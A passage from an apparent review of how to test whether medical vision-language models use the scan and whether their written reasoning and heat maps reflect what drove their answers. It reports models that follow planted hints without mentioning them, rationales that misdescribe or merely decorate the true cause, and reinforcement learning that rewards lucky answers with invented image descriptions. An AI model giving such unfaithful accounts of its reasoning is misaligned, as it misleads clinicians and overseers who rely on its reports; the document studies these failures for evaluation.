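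For Ovis, this "Prior Harnessing Index" averaged 1.20 on a set of college-level questions, whose wording helps a lot, and −0.41 on VQA-RAD, whose short questions contain few clues. Mirages were still common on VQA-RAD. If the second cause is real, rewording benchmark questions won't remove it. Ben-Levi and colleagues offer the second cause as a hypothesis based on correlations. Their labels also share the weakness of every removal test, since a model that gives the same answer without the image may still have used the image when it was there.

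### Swapping in another patient's scan

Lotfinia and colleagues avoid this problem by always giving the model a real X-ray but changing which patient it comes from. They tested eight open-weight systems. Five take an image and a question: Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B, Mistral-Small-4-119B, and the medical models MedGemma-1.5-4B and LLaVA-Med-7B. Two are text-only controls, which get the question without the X-ray. The last is a set of image classifiers, one for each finding, built on an image encoder called RAD-DINO. It never processes the question's text.

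The 2,548 yes-or-no questions come from three sources based on MIMIC-CXR. In 452 questions, the finding is present and a radiologist has drawn a box around it. Another 1,400 ask about findings that are present in 650 cases and absent in 750. The other 696 ask whether a sentence from a report, usually with a planted error, describes the X-ray.

For each question about a finding, the researchers replaced the original X-ray twice, once with an X-ray from a patient with the same label for that finding and once with an X-ray from a patient with the opposite label. They then calculated three measures for the answers that had been correct on the original X-ray.

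- The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the share that stayed the same after the same-label swap.
- The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the share that changed after the opposite-label swap.
- The swap specificity premium (SSP) is OFR − (100 − UAR). It subtracts the changes that any new X-ray would cause, whatever its label.

Qwen3-VL-32B kept 74.3% of its correct answers after the same-label swap, so it changed 25.7% for no good reason. After the opposite-label swap it changed 48.4%. Its premium is

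$$48.4 - (100 - 74.3) = 22.7$$

A system that gives one fixed answer to each question scores zero, however accurate it looks.

| System | UAR (%) | OFR (%) | SSP | Accuracy on all questions (%) | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 | 72.2* | uses image |
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 | 68.8 | uses image |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 | 58.2 | uses image |
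| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 | 65.0 | uses image |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 | 46.6 | unstable |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100 | 0 | 0 | 47.9 | ignores image |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 55.3 | ignores image |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (no image) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 40.7 | ignores image |

*RAD-DINO answered only the 1,852 questions about findings.

LLaVA-Med received every X-ray and answered "Yes" each time. Mistral changed its answers about as often when the label stayed the same as when the label changed. The other three vision-language models used the image. All the systems fell into the same groups on 1,380 CheXpert questions from a different hospital.

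Lotfinia and colleagues stress that even the models that use the image kept about half of their correct answers when the replacement X-ray had the opposite label. The wording of the question cannot be the only cause, because RAD-DINO, which takes no question as input, also kept 40% of its correct answers. Some answers stayed the same because the model misread the new X-ray. Averaged over both swaps, Qwen answered correctly for 61% of the replacement X-rays, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The swap results therefore depend on both whether a model uses the image and how accurately it interprets it.

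A positive premium doesn't show that the model used the finding either. The replacements match only on the label, so they can differ in other findings and in tubes and devices. The invented model that detects effusions from chest drains would do well on this test.

Text-only controls show how well a model can score on a benchmark from the questions alone. Without the X-rays, MedGemma-27B-text scored 55.3% overall, ahead of two models that had them. On the 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8%, 4.5 points above Gemma-4-26B, by answering "Yes" to nearly all of them. A program that always says "Yes" would have scored 100%. On the 1,400 questions with a more even mix of answers, it scored 46.4%. Lotfinia and colleagues also compared balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on "Yes" and "No" cases, on the 1,976 questions that can't be answered without the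 X-ray. The text-only control trailed Gemma by 10.4 points, Qwen by 7.7 and MedGemma-1.5-4B by 4.6.

The models did worse with the report sentences. When judging whether a sentence fitted the X-ray, Gemma and Qwen had no better balanced accuracy than the text-only control. This makes it less likely that these models could check their own rationales against the scan.

Similar problems occur outside chest X-rays. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested SlideChat, an open-weight model that answers questions about pathology slides. It got 74.82% of 1,227 multiple-choice questions right with the slide and 74.41% without it, and giving it the wrong slide made no measurable difference. The language model that SlideChat's developers started from scored only 43.52% without slides, so SlideChat gained about 31 points from patterns in its training data unrelated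 to the slide. A second pathology model, WSI-LLaVA, lost a few points when it didn't have the right slide.

### Covering or erasing the finding

To test whether a model relied on the finding itself, Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the radiologist's box on the 452 X-rays that had one. The causal grounding rate is the share of correct answers that changed. Because a black rectangle anywhere might change a model's answer, they also blacked out an area of the same size elsewhere on the X-ray. The irrelevant-mask stability is the share of correct answers that stayed the same when they did this. The grounding specificity premium is the causal grounding rate minus the share of correct answers that the irrelevant rectangle changed.

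For MedGemma-1.5-4B, covering the box changed 33.5% of the correct answers. With a rectangle in a far corner of the image, 94.4% survived, so the premium is

$$33.5 - (100 - 94.4) = 27.9$$

A corner is an easy comparison because it often contains little to cover. With the rectangle at a matched position, usually the mirror image of the marked box on the other side of the chest, 84.7% of correct answers stayed the same, and the premium for covering the marked evidence fell to 18.2 percentage points. Covering that evidence still changed more answers, but two thirds of the correct answers stayed the same with it covered.

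That doesn't mean two thirds of the answers ignored the disease. RAD-DINO, which uses only the image, changed just 6.3% of its correct answers. Fluid in the lungs can be spread across both sides, and a large effusion can extend beyond its box. Two radiologists checked 120 of the boxes and thought only 58 and 47, respectively, covered the main location of the finding.

Two of the radiologists also took the test, reading 200 X-rays, half of which showed the finding in question. They scored 86% and 82%, while the eight systems scored between 50% and 73%. When a rectangle covered the box, one radiologist changed 38.4% of previously correct answers and the other changed 13.3%. The vision-language models that use the image changed 20.5% to 27.7%. Radiologists evidently differ a great deal in how much they can infer from the rest of the film, so there is no obvious rate that a model should match.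 All three radiologists read another 80 X-rays, all of which showed the finding, and scored between 59% and 81%. LLaVA-Med scored 100% on these because it always answered "Yes".

Lotfinia and colleagues note that a better test would remove the finding and leave the rest of the X-ray looking natural. They did not test closed commercial systems, and Asadi and colleagues and Vohra tested commercial models only by withholding images. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) fills much of this gap. The study tested nine commercial models, including Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on colonoscopy images, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound, MRI and CT.

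In 219 images with an outlined lesion, they used an inpainting program to fill the lesion with plausible surrounding tissue. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion alone. Each model then answered a question such as "Is there a polyp in this image?" The main measure is

$$\text{evidence sensitivity gap} = P(\text{"absent" or refer} \mid \text{lesion erased}) - P(\text{"absent" or refer} \mid \text{control edit})$$

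where "refer" means that the model passes the case on instead of answering. The gap is zero for a model that always gives the same answer, and also for one that says "absent" whenever it detects an edit. A model that relied entirely on the lesion would score 1.

The nine models answered correctly on 82.9% to 88.8% of the original images. After the lesion was removed, they still reported it in 41.1% to 61.6% of cases, and their gaps ranged from 0.269 to 0.470. None of them reported a lesion on a blank grey image, so all nine would have passed a test that only removed the whole image.

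Some of the persistent answers may be reasonable, because an erasure can leave behind part of a lesion or its side effects. But the models still reported the finding 43.3% of the time on 20 erased images that specialists had accepted. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 31.7% to 56.1%, because there were so few images. The models also reported findings on 9.0% to 30.9% of images that had never contained a lesion, so ordinary false alarms account for only part of the effect. A rationale that described the lesion would have left out whatever else the models were using.

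Gurram and colleagues then trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on erased and control-edited images. It reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions, and its gap rose to 0.758. But on 103 pairs of unedited frames from colonoscopy videos, one with a polyp and one without, its gap was 0.243, no better than before the training. It had apparently learned something about edited images that didn't carry over to real ones. A later version, also trained on unedited images, reached a gap of 0.612 on pairs from a hospital that had supplied no training images.

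### Stable and confident answers

Developers often check reliability by rewording a question to see whether the answer changes, but a model that ignores the scan can pass this check. In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested five versions of two open-weight models, MedGemma-4B and LLaVA-Rad, on chest X-rays. They call an answer "dangerous" if it stays the same under every rewording and also when the X-ray is missing. On PadChest, a Spanish dataset, rewording changed only 1.5% of LLaVA-Rad's answers, and 98.5% of its answers were dangerous. It was right 82.6% of the time, but answering "Yes" to every question would have been right 81% of the time.

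Across ten combinations of model and dataset, versions whose answers changed less under rewording tended to have a higher share of dangerous answers (correlation −0.89). This is partly true by definition, because an answer that changes under rewording can't count as dangerous. A fairer measure is the share of all answers, stable or not, that stay the same without the X-ray, which can be calculated from the published counts. Sadanandan and Behzadan trained MedGemma to answer reworded questions consistently. On the MIMIC-CXR questions, the share of answers that changed under rewording fell from 42.9% to 4.1%, while the share that stayed the same without the X-ray rose from 55% to 81%. So the concern that more stable answers depend less on the X-ray holds up for MedGemma. But the same training made LLaVA-Rad's answers on PadChest less stable, and the share that stayed the same without the X-ray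 fell from 99% to 65%.

This is still a removal test, and a model that answers "Yes" by default can also answer "Yes" because the X-ray shows the disease. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore also swapped in random X-rays. Depending on the model and dataset, 78% to 97% of the dangerous answers stayed the same, compared with 26% to 77% of the stable answers that had changed when the X-ray was missing. The random X-rays weren't matched by label, so some unchanged answers will have been right for the new X-ray, but the difference supports their reading. In an earlier paper, *PSF-Med* (2026), the same two researchers raised the same suspicion about the larger MedGemma-27B, whose answers were stable under rewording and often the same without the image. In Zhang and colleagues' pathology tests, SlideChat had the most stable answers of four systems, though its accuracy didn't depend on the slide.

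High confidence doesn't identify the answers that depend on the scan either. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that the dangerous answers on PadChest were more confident on average than those that depended on the X-ray but changed under rewording. Lotfinia and colleagues covered the region a radiologist had marked and compared the correct answers that changed with those that didn't. Qwen3-VL-32B's average confidence was 82.3% for the answers that changed and 93.5% for the rest. For MedGemma-1.5-4B the figures were 95.0% and 99.7%, and for Gemma-4-26B they were 97.9% and 99.7%. This may be partly because an answer that is only just "Yes" is easier to change by covering part of the scan. Even so, a hospital that accepted only the most confident answers would tend to keep those that don't change when the marked region is covered.

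## Whether the written reasoning drives the answer

A model that uses the scan may still write a rationale that played no part in its answer. Researchers test for this in two ways. They change the input, for example by adding a colleague's opinion to the prompt, and if the answer changes, they check whether the rationale mentions what was changed in the input. Or they change the rationale and check whether the answer changes with it.

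A model can fail the input test and pass the rationale test. The invented model that detects effusions from chest drains fails the input test because its rationale never mentions drains. If the drain leads it to write "the right costophrenic angle is blunted", and it bases its "Yes" on that sentence, then changing "blunted" to "sharp" would change the answer to "No". The model would pass the rationale test, even though a doctor reading the rationale would not learn about the drain.

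### Right answers with flawed descriptions

An earlier approach was to ask doctors to grade the model's rationale. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, on 207 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. They prompted it to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and then reason step by step to an answer. GPT-4V got 81.6% right, compared with 77.8% for nine physicians who each answered questions in their own specialty without looking anything up.

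The physicians then compared each part of GPT-4V's rationale with the journal's official explanation. GPT-4V gave a flawed rationale for 35.5% of its correct answers. The image description was flawed most often, in 27.2% of correct answers, compared with 12.4% for the reasoning and 8.9% for the medical knowledge. In one case GPT-4V correctly identified malignant syphilis but didn't recognise that the two skin lesions in the picture came from the same disease.

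These figures measure clinical correctness rather than faithfulness, because the physicians couldn't know how GPT-4V had reached its answers. They also depend on who graded them, since only one physician judged each question. When Jin and colleagues had a second physician grade the 34 internal medicine cases, the two agreed only moderately on the image descriptions (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Physicians who answered more of the questions correctly also tended to find more flaws, so the others may have missed some.

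Newer models make similar mistakes. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports that some models gave correct answers while describing features that weren't in the image. In the same paper, asking for step-by-step reasoning on about 100 questions from the *New England Journal* and VQA-RAD lowered the accuracy of every model except OpenAI's o4-mini, which gained 2 to 5 points. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) likewise finds that models often answer questions about medical images less accurately when they reason first.

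The drop in accuracy is weak evidence that rationales affect answers, since asking for them should otherwise make no difference. But asking for reasoning also changes the prompt, so the comparison can't show that the rationale's content changed the answers.

### Planting a cue

To check whether a rationale names the cause of an answer, researchers have to know the cause, and the easiest way to know it is to plant it themselves. Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, with 1,000 chest X-rays that experts had already annotated. A radiologist wrote 32 questions about the X-rays, covering whether a finding was present, how severe it was, which side was worse, and where the tip of a catheter lay.

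Each model answered with and without a planted cue. Two of the five cues were text, either another radiologist's opinion or the supposedly correct answer. The other three changed the image by adding a bounding box, a heat map or a black box. Some cues pointed to the correct answer and some away from it. A language model then scored each rationale on three axes.

- Clinical fidelity: does the rationale mention the observations that the answer requires, without inventing any?
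- Causal attribution: does it report that the cue influenced the decision, and how?
- Confidence calibration: does its tone of confidence suit the quality of its findings?

Moll and colleagues checked the automatic scores against four radiologists' scores on a sample. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau-b, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The automatic scores agreed well with the radiologists on attribution (0.670), moderately on fidelity (0.387) and hardly at all on confidence (0.091). The radiologists also agreed poorly with one another about confidence, which the study leaves out of its rankings.

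The proprietary models averaged 25.0% on attribution and the open ones 1.4%, so the open models' rationales almost never reported the influence of a cue. The gap on clinical fidelity was much smaller, 36.1% to 31.7%. Some open models gave correct answers as often as the proprietary ones, so their accuracy would not have revealed the problem with their rationales. The comparison covers few developers, since all three proprietary models belong to Google's Gemini 2.5 family and the open ones are MedGemma-4B, HealthGPT-M3 and LlamaV-o1.

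Text cues changed the explanations more than image cues did. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) found a related imbalance with non-medical images. They asked the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colours of polygons in 50 scenes where it had answered correctly without cues. When marks in the image endorsed a wrong option, the model chose that option in 88% of scenes, and in 80% of scenes it chose it without mentioning the marks. Adding a written hint for the same option raised wrong answers to 98%, but wrong answers that mentioned neither cue fell to 12%.

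Anyone who counted only the silent errors would think the model had improved. Most of the rationales now mentioned the written hint, and only 8 of the 49 rationales for wrong answers mentioned the marks. Asking the model to state its evidence and acknowledge any cues didn't help it resist them. In 40 matched scenes, it mentioned a cue every time it followed one but still chose the wrong option in 39. Moll and colleagues also warn that a model may acknowledge a cue without basing its explanation on the evidence.

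Larger commercial models are also easy to mislead with text. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The researchers ended the prompt with a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B." The questions had no images, so the results apply only to how these models use text.

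| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Rationale mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Claude chose the hinted option about 80% of the time whether or not its rationale mentioned the hint. Afolabi and colleagues searched the rationales for set phrases such as "based on the hint", so they may have missed subtler mentions. They also concede that following an explicit hint is unsurprising in models trained to follow instructions.

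They also added a second, subtler cue by showing the models three solved examples in which the correct answer was always option B. This had almost no effect. When B was wrong, the models chose it only 1% or 2% of the time. None of their rationales mentioned the position of the correct answers in the examples, but this omission was not a failure because the position hardly affected which option the models chose.

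Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that omitting a hint doesn't always make a rationale unfaithful. A few sentences can't list everything that influenced an answer, so a rationale may be incomplete without being false. In their tests on text questions that require multi-step reasoning, models mentioned the hint much more often when given more room to write, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

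The objection applies to the licensing-exam test, which asked for only two to four sentences of reasoning. But that limit left room to mention the hint, as Claude did in half of its rationales. Completeness also matters to a doctor. If a colleague's mistaken note changed a diagnosis, a rationale could list three true findings and still omit the note, which most needed checking.

### Removing the evidence that a rationale cites

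Besides artificial cues, researchers can test whether the ordinary facts in a rationale affected the answer. In another test, Afolabi and colleagues had the models support each step of their reasoning with an exact quotation from the question. They then blacked out the quoted words and asked again. They call this removing a reasoning step, but it changes the input rather than the rationale.

Only 10% to 12% of these removals changed the answer. Average accuracy fell by 2 points for ChatGPT and 5 for Gemini. Claude's drop is 1 point in the text but 8 in the table. Removals were more likely to correct a wrong answer than to make a right one wrong, which the researchers take as a sign that the steps were rationalisations. That result rests on very few questions, because ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers to correct.

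The low rate of change is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the paper's printed example, a baby with silver hair and repeated infections has Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. Blacking out "recurrent bacterial infections" leaves a later mention that the baby "has already been hospitalized multiple times due to his bacterial infections", along with the silver hair and the telltale blood cells. A good doctor who had relied on the infections would therefore give the same diagnosis after the removal.

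*Walk the Talk?* (2025) measures more directly how well a model's explanations match what drives its answers. It changes facts in a question, such as the patient's age or a test result, and compares how much each change affects the answer with how often the explanations cite that fact as a reason. On 30 medical exam questions, GPT-3.5's explanations scored 0.50 for faithfulness (90% credible interval 0.18 to 0.77). Explanations from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are more capable models, scored lower. Clinical test results tended to have large effects on the answers, but the explanations didn't consistently cite them.

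Models may miss a change to the question. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute form and chose the same drug. The researchers made similar changes to severity, negation, age and sex in thousands of text questions. In 72.9% of cases, the rationale didn't mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same.

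Two clinicians reviewed 197 altered questions and thought the original answer was still defensible for 98.5% of them, so the unchanged answers aren't the problem. The evidence is in the rationales, which didn't reflect the changes. Even so, a model may have processed the new detail and treated it as irrelevant, as a doctor might with a change in the patient's age. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't detect this.

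### Editing the rationale

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced the method of editing a model's reasoning to see whether its answer changes. They found that a general-purpose language model relied heavily on its reasoning for algebra problems but hardly at all for easy science questions. Bhowal and Mahanta adapted the method to medical images in a procedure called CoT-Mediate. They tested LLaVA-Med and the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma on 1,000 items each from VQA-RAD. Their main results are based on the roughly 500 items per model that have a fixed set of answers, mostly yes or no.

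1. The model looks at the image, writes its reasoning and answers the question.
2. GPT-4o-mini changes one clinical detail in the reasoning. It may change the side, presence, severity, size, location or density of a finding, or the diagnosis.
3. GPT-4o-mini also states the implied answer, meaning the one that a reader would give from the edited text alone. The researchers count only edits whose implied answer differs from the model's original answer.
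4. The model sees the same image and question again, now with the edited reasoning, and gives a new answer.

Suppose the question is "Is the effusion on the right side?" and the model writes "Fluid blunts the right costophrenic angle" and answers "Yes". The edit changes "right" to "left", so the implied answer is "No". If the model now answers "No", the researchers count the case as faithful mediation, because the answer followed the reasoning. If it still answers "Yes", they call the answer decoupled. A few questions, such as those about the type of MRI scan, have more than two possible answers, so the model can also give one that is neither the original nor the implied answer.

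The Mediation Faithfulness Score is the share of these edits that the model followed:

$$\text{MFS} = \frac{\text{cases where the model gave the implied answer}}{\text{cases where the edit should have changed the answer}}$$

For example, 38 edits swapped left and right in MedGemma's reasoning. The model gave the answer that the edited reasoning implied in 18 cases, so its score for left and right was 47.4%.

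The researchers presented each edit in two ways. In one, they put the edited text in the prompt under the heading "Evidence" and instructed the model to base its answer only on that text. In the other, they put it where the model's own reasoning would normally go and had the model generate only the answer. The second is the stronger test because the model processes the text as if it had written it, so it can't treat the text as somebody else's claim.

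| Edited detail | LLaVA-Med, as evidence | LLaVA-Med, as its own words | MedGemma, as evidence | MedGemma, as its own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All edits | 33.3% | 73.5% | 55.9% | 61.6% |
| Presence or absence | 42.4% | 86.0% | 71.9% | 74.3% |
| Size | 17.5% | 72.5% | 44.8% | 63.5% |
| Density | 23.5% | 47.1% | 36.7% | 38.5% |
| Left or right | 3.4% | 17.2% | 26.3% | 47.4% |

LLaVA-Med followed nearly three quarters of edits when they replaced its own words, but only a minority when they were presented as evidence. From the evidence test alone, its reasoning would have seemed to have little effect on its answers. Presentation made much less difference for MedGemma, about 5 percentage points on the same questions. Bhowal and Mahanta conclude that presenting edits as evidence gives a lower bound on how much the reasoning matters. Both models' overall scores fit this conclusion, but MedGemma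 followed edits to the location of a finding slightly less often when they replaced its own words (42.1%) than when they were presented as evidence (47.2%).

Paraphrases that kept every fact the same changed only 0.5% to 3.3% of answers, so the models were responding to the clinical content and not just to changes in wording.

Both models handled left and right badly. Left-right edits had the lowest scores in three of the four columns, and in the fourth, only density and location edits scored lower. Bhowal and Mahanta suspect that the models represent sides poorly, which would be dangerous because a mix-up can lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side. There were only 29 left-right edits for LLaVA-Med and 38 for MedGemma.

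The type of edit may also explain part of the difference. If the question is "Is the heart enlarged?" and the edited reasoning says "the heart is not enlarged", the model can almost copy out the answer. Edits like this, which change whether a finding is present, made up well over half of LLaVA-Med's total and raised its overall score. To follow a left-right edit, the model has to compare the side in the reasoning with the side in the question. Some left-right edits may also not settle the answer, because moving an effusion to the left in the text doesn't rule out a second one on the right, which the scan may still show.

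### Who the text is said to come from

Models might follow inserted text because it seems to come from an expert. According to Bhowal and Mahanta, an earlier benchmark, EchoBench, found that medical vision-language models adjust their answers to the user's apparent authority, but it varied both who the user was and what the user claimed. To separate the two, Bhowal and Mahanta kept the edited text identical and changed only its label. They also dropped the instruction to rely on the text.

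| Label on the edited text | LLaVA-Med answers that changed | MedGemma answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Evidence" | 38.0% | 46.9% |
| "A senior radiologist's note" | 26.8% | 46.1% |
| "A medical student's note" | 25.3% | 42.5% |
| "Your own earlier finding" | 18.4% | 45.9% |

MedGemma gave the senior radiologist slightly more weight than the student, a difference of 3.6 points that is unlikely to be chance. LLaVA-Med showed no clear difference between the two. Neither model followed the senior radiologist more than text labelled only "Evidence", so deference to rank explains little of these results.

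Following instructions matters more, at least for MedGemma. Without the instruction to rely only on the text, the share of its answers that changed fell from 55.9% to 46.9%. The instruction made no significant difference to LLaVA-Med.

LLaVA-Med adopted the answer implied by a text in only 16.0% of cases when the prompt labelled the text "Your own earlier finding", but in 73.5% when the text replaced the model's own reasoning. Telling a model that it wrote something is therefore not equivalent to putting the words into its reasoning. Bhowal and Mahanta suggest that the rate was lower with the label because training may have taught LLaVA-Med to treat users' claims as authoritative and its own as open to revision.

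MedGemma's accuracy fell sharply when the prompt presented wrong text as evidence. It answered 80.8% of the yes-or-no questions correctly at first, 71.8% when shown its own unedited reasoning as evidence, and 47.6% when shown the edited version. If a hospital puts a referral letter or an earlier finding into the prompt, an error in it is therefore likely to affect the answer.

### What following an edit proves

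High scores on this test show that inserted reasoning can change an answer, but not that the original reasoning produced the original answer. Similarly, a radiologist who has seen fluid on the right might give way when a colleague insists it is on the left, but that doesn't mean the colleague was responsible for the radiologist's first opinion.

As a control, the researchers also asked each question with the image and no reasoning. In 89.5% of the cases they counted, LLaVA-Med gave the same answer as it did when its original reasoning was presented as evidence. For MedGemma, the figure was 82.0%. The models could therefore reach their answer without the rationale in most cases, even though a contrary rationale could often overturn it. Either the text or the image may be enough when the two agree, and the test creates a conflict between them that doesn't arise in normal use.

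A strong effect of the rationale on the answer also doesn't show whether the rationale depends on the scan. When the researchers replaced the image with a grey rectangle, the share of answers that changed with the edited text rose by 12.4 points for MedGemma but only 2.4 for LLaVA-Med. The real image had evidently stopped MedGemma from following the false text in some cases, and LLaVA-Med in far fewer. That fits the image-swap tests by Lotfinia and colleagues, in which LLaVA-Med answered "Yes" whatever X-ray it received. Although LLaVA-Med has the higher mediation score, its reasoning may depend less on the scan than MedGemma's.

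High scores don't rule out a hidden cause either. Zaman and Srivastava used causal mediation analysis, which traces how a cause acts through an intermediate step, and found that a hint can change an answer through the rationale even when the rationale never mentions it. They offer this as a reason not to dismiss such rationales as unfaithful. But a chest drain could affect an answer in the same way, and a rationale that didn't mention the drain would leave out the cause of errors in other patients.

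Researchers distinguish contextual from parametric faithfulness. A rationale is contextually faithful if changing the text in the model's context changes the answer in the expected way. It is parametrically faithful if removing the knowledge it relies on from the model's parameters changes the answer. For instance, a researcher might train a model to forget that a blunted costophrenic angle suggests fluid. If the model still answered "Yes" to the same X-rays, it hadn't needed the fact its rationale cited. Tutek and colleagues (2025) have used this kind of unlearning on text-only models. Bhowal and Mahanta test only contextual faithfulness and describe parametric faithfulness as a separate target.

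### Larger models and reasoning models

Both models in the CoT-Mediate study are small and write short rationales, averaging 11 words for LLaVA-Med and 30 for MedGemma. Changing one detail in an 11-word rationale changes much of what it says, and results from such short rationales may not carry over to models that write several paragraphs before they answer.

Tests of longer reasoning in text-only models had very different results. Xu and colleagues edited the reasoning of 14 language models on medical exam questions by cutting it in half, deleting a step, replacing a decisive word, adding a neutral sentence or swapping two steps. The accuracy of 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, changed by 1.6 points or less. HuatuoGPT-o1 and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 were also among the 11, so training them specifically to reason at length evidently didn't make their answers depend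 on that reasoning.

Differences between the studies explain some of the apparent conflict in their results. Most of the edits to the text-only models' reasoning damage it without pointing to a different answer, whereas every edit in CoT-Mediate implies a particular one. The text-only models could also keep reasoning after the edit and solve the problem again from the question, while LLaVA-Med and MedGemma had to answer immediately. Accuracy can also stay the same when individual answers change, if as many become correct as become incorrect. Together, the studies suggest that models often don't need their written reasoning but will follow it if it clearly contradicts the answer they would have given.

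Xu and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" if it doesn't drive the answer. They point out that this is a weaker criticism than calling it unfaithful, which would mean it misdescribes what did drive the answer. Decorative reasoning may still give a doctor something useful to check, which is all that Fok and Weld ask of an explanation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) take a similar position in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They want developers to verify written reasoning before treating it as an account of how a model works, but would keep using it for communication and monitoring.

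Models that reason about images seem to follow incorrect reasoning when they are given it. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* reports that inserting incorrect reasoning into the prompt makes open-weight vision-language models much less reliable, and that closed models fail in similar ways. The open-weight models had undergone reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The tests used general images, so they support the CoT-Mediate results only indirectly.

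Reinforcement learning may also weaken the link between the scan and the written reasoning. If developers reward only the final answer and don't also train the reasoning, a model can earn the reward with a lucky guess and an invented description. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist test for this by giving models real, blank and shuffled images from four sets of medical questions. They count how often a model makes claims about what it sees but gives the same answer whatever the image. A summary of the work, Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, reports that this kind of reinforcement learning made models more accurate on medical benchmarks but less reliant on the image.

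Researchers still don't know whether the leading commercial models base their answers about scans on their written reasoning. The hint tests on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro used 2025 models and no images, and Moll and colleagues changed the input rather than the reasoning. The stronger version of CoT-Mediate requires writing into the model's reasoning, which companies may not allow with closed models. Outside researchers would then have to use the weaker version, which presents the edits as evidence and made LLaVA-Med's reasoning look mostly irrelevant.

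## Whether heat maps show the evidence the model used

Two attribution methods can highlight quite different parts of the same scan for the same model, so a heat map is not necessarily safer than a written rationale just because it contains no wording that could mislead.

### How the maps are made

Gradient methods measure how much a small change in the input would change the model's output. The simplest version does this for every pixel. Integrated gradients, a refinement, adds up the gradients as the image fades in from a blank starting picture. Grad-CAM works on feature maps instead, which are coarse grids inside an image classifier. Each grid records how strongly some learned pattern appears at each position. da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, gives the calculation as

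$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

where $y^c$ is the model's score for diagnosis $c$, $A_{ij}^k$ is the value of feature map $k$ at position $(i,j)$, and $Z$ is the number of positions. The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is the average effect of feature map $k$ on the score. The heat map $L^c$ is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative totals set to zero by the function ReLU.

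Suppose an effusion classifier had only two feature maps, one for blurred lower edges with a weight of 0.8 and one for sharp edges with a weight of −0.3. If their values at the right lung base are 2 and 1, the total is 0.8 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.3, and Grad-CAM colours that spot. If their values in the upper lung are 0 and 1, the total is −0.3, which Grad-CAM changes to zero, leaving the spot blank. The map therefore shows only evidence for the diagnosis. Software then stretches the coarse grid of totals over the X-ray, which is why Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs.

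Attention maps take almost no extra computation, because a vision-language model already computes the attention weights they show. Whenever the model generates a token, it draws information from earlier tokens, including the visual ones, and the weights set how much it draws from each. MedGemma's 256 visual tokens give a map of 16 by 16 squares. A high weight means that the model drew information from that square, but it doesn't show whether the information made the answer more or less likely, or affected it at all.

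Occlusion directly tests how much each part of a scan affects the model's output. Researchers cover one part, run the model again and record the change, then repeat this for each remaining part. A 16 by 16 grid takes 256 runs. The method can miss duplicated evidence. If either of two signs would be enough for a "Yes", covering them one at a time changes the output little, so both look irrelevant.

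Users can also ask a vision-language model for the coordinates of its evidence. Like a rationale written after the answer, these coordinates may be unrelated to how the model reached that answer.

### Matching the radiologist and matching the model

Studies of heat maps often merge the question of whether a map matches the area a radiologist would mark with the question of whether it matches the area the model used. For the invented model that detects effusions from chest drains, an accurate map would colour the drain, which is outside the radiologist's box. A map that coloured the costophrenic angle would fit the box but would not show what the model used. So when a map misses the box, the map could be inaccurate, or the model could have used the wrong area.

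*Improving explainable AI with patch perturbation-based evaluation pipeline* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2023) looked at 55 uses of explanation methods in COVID-19 imaging and found that only 8 included any assessment by human experts.

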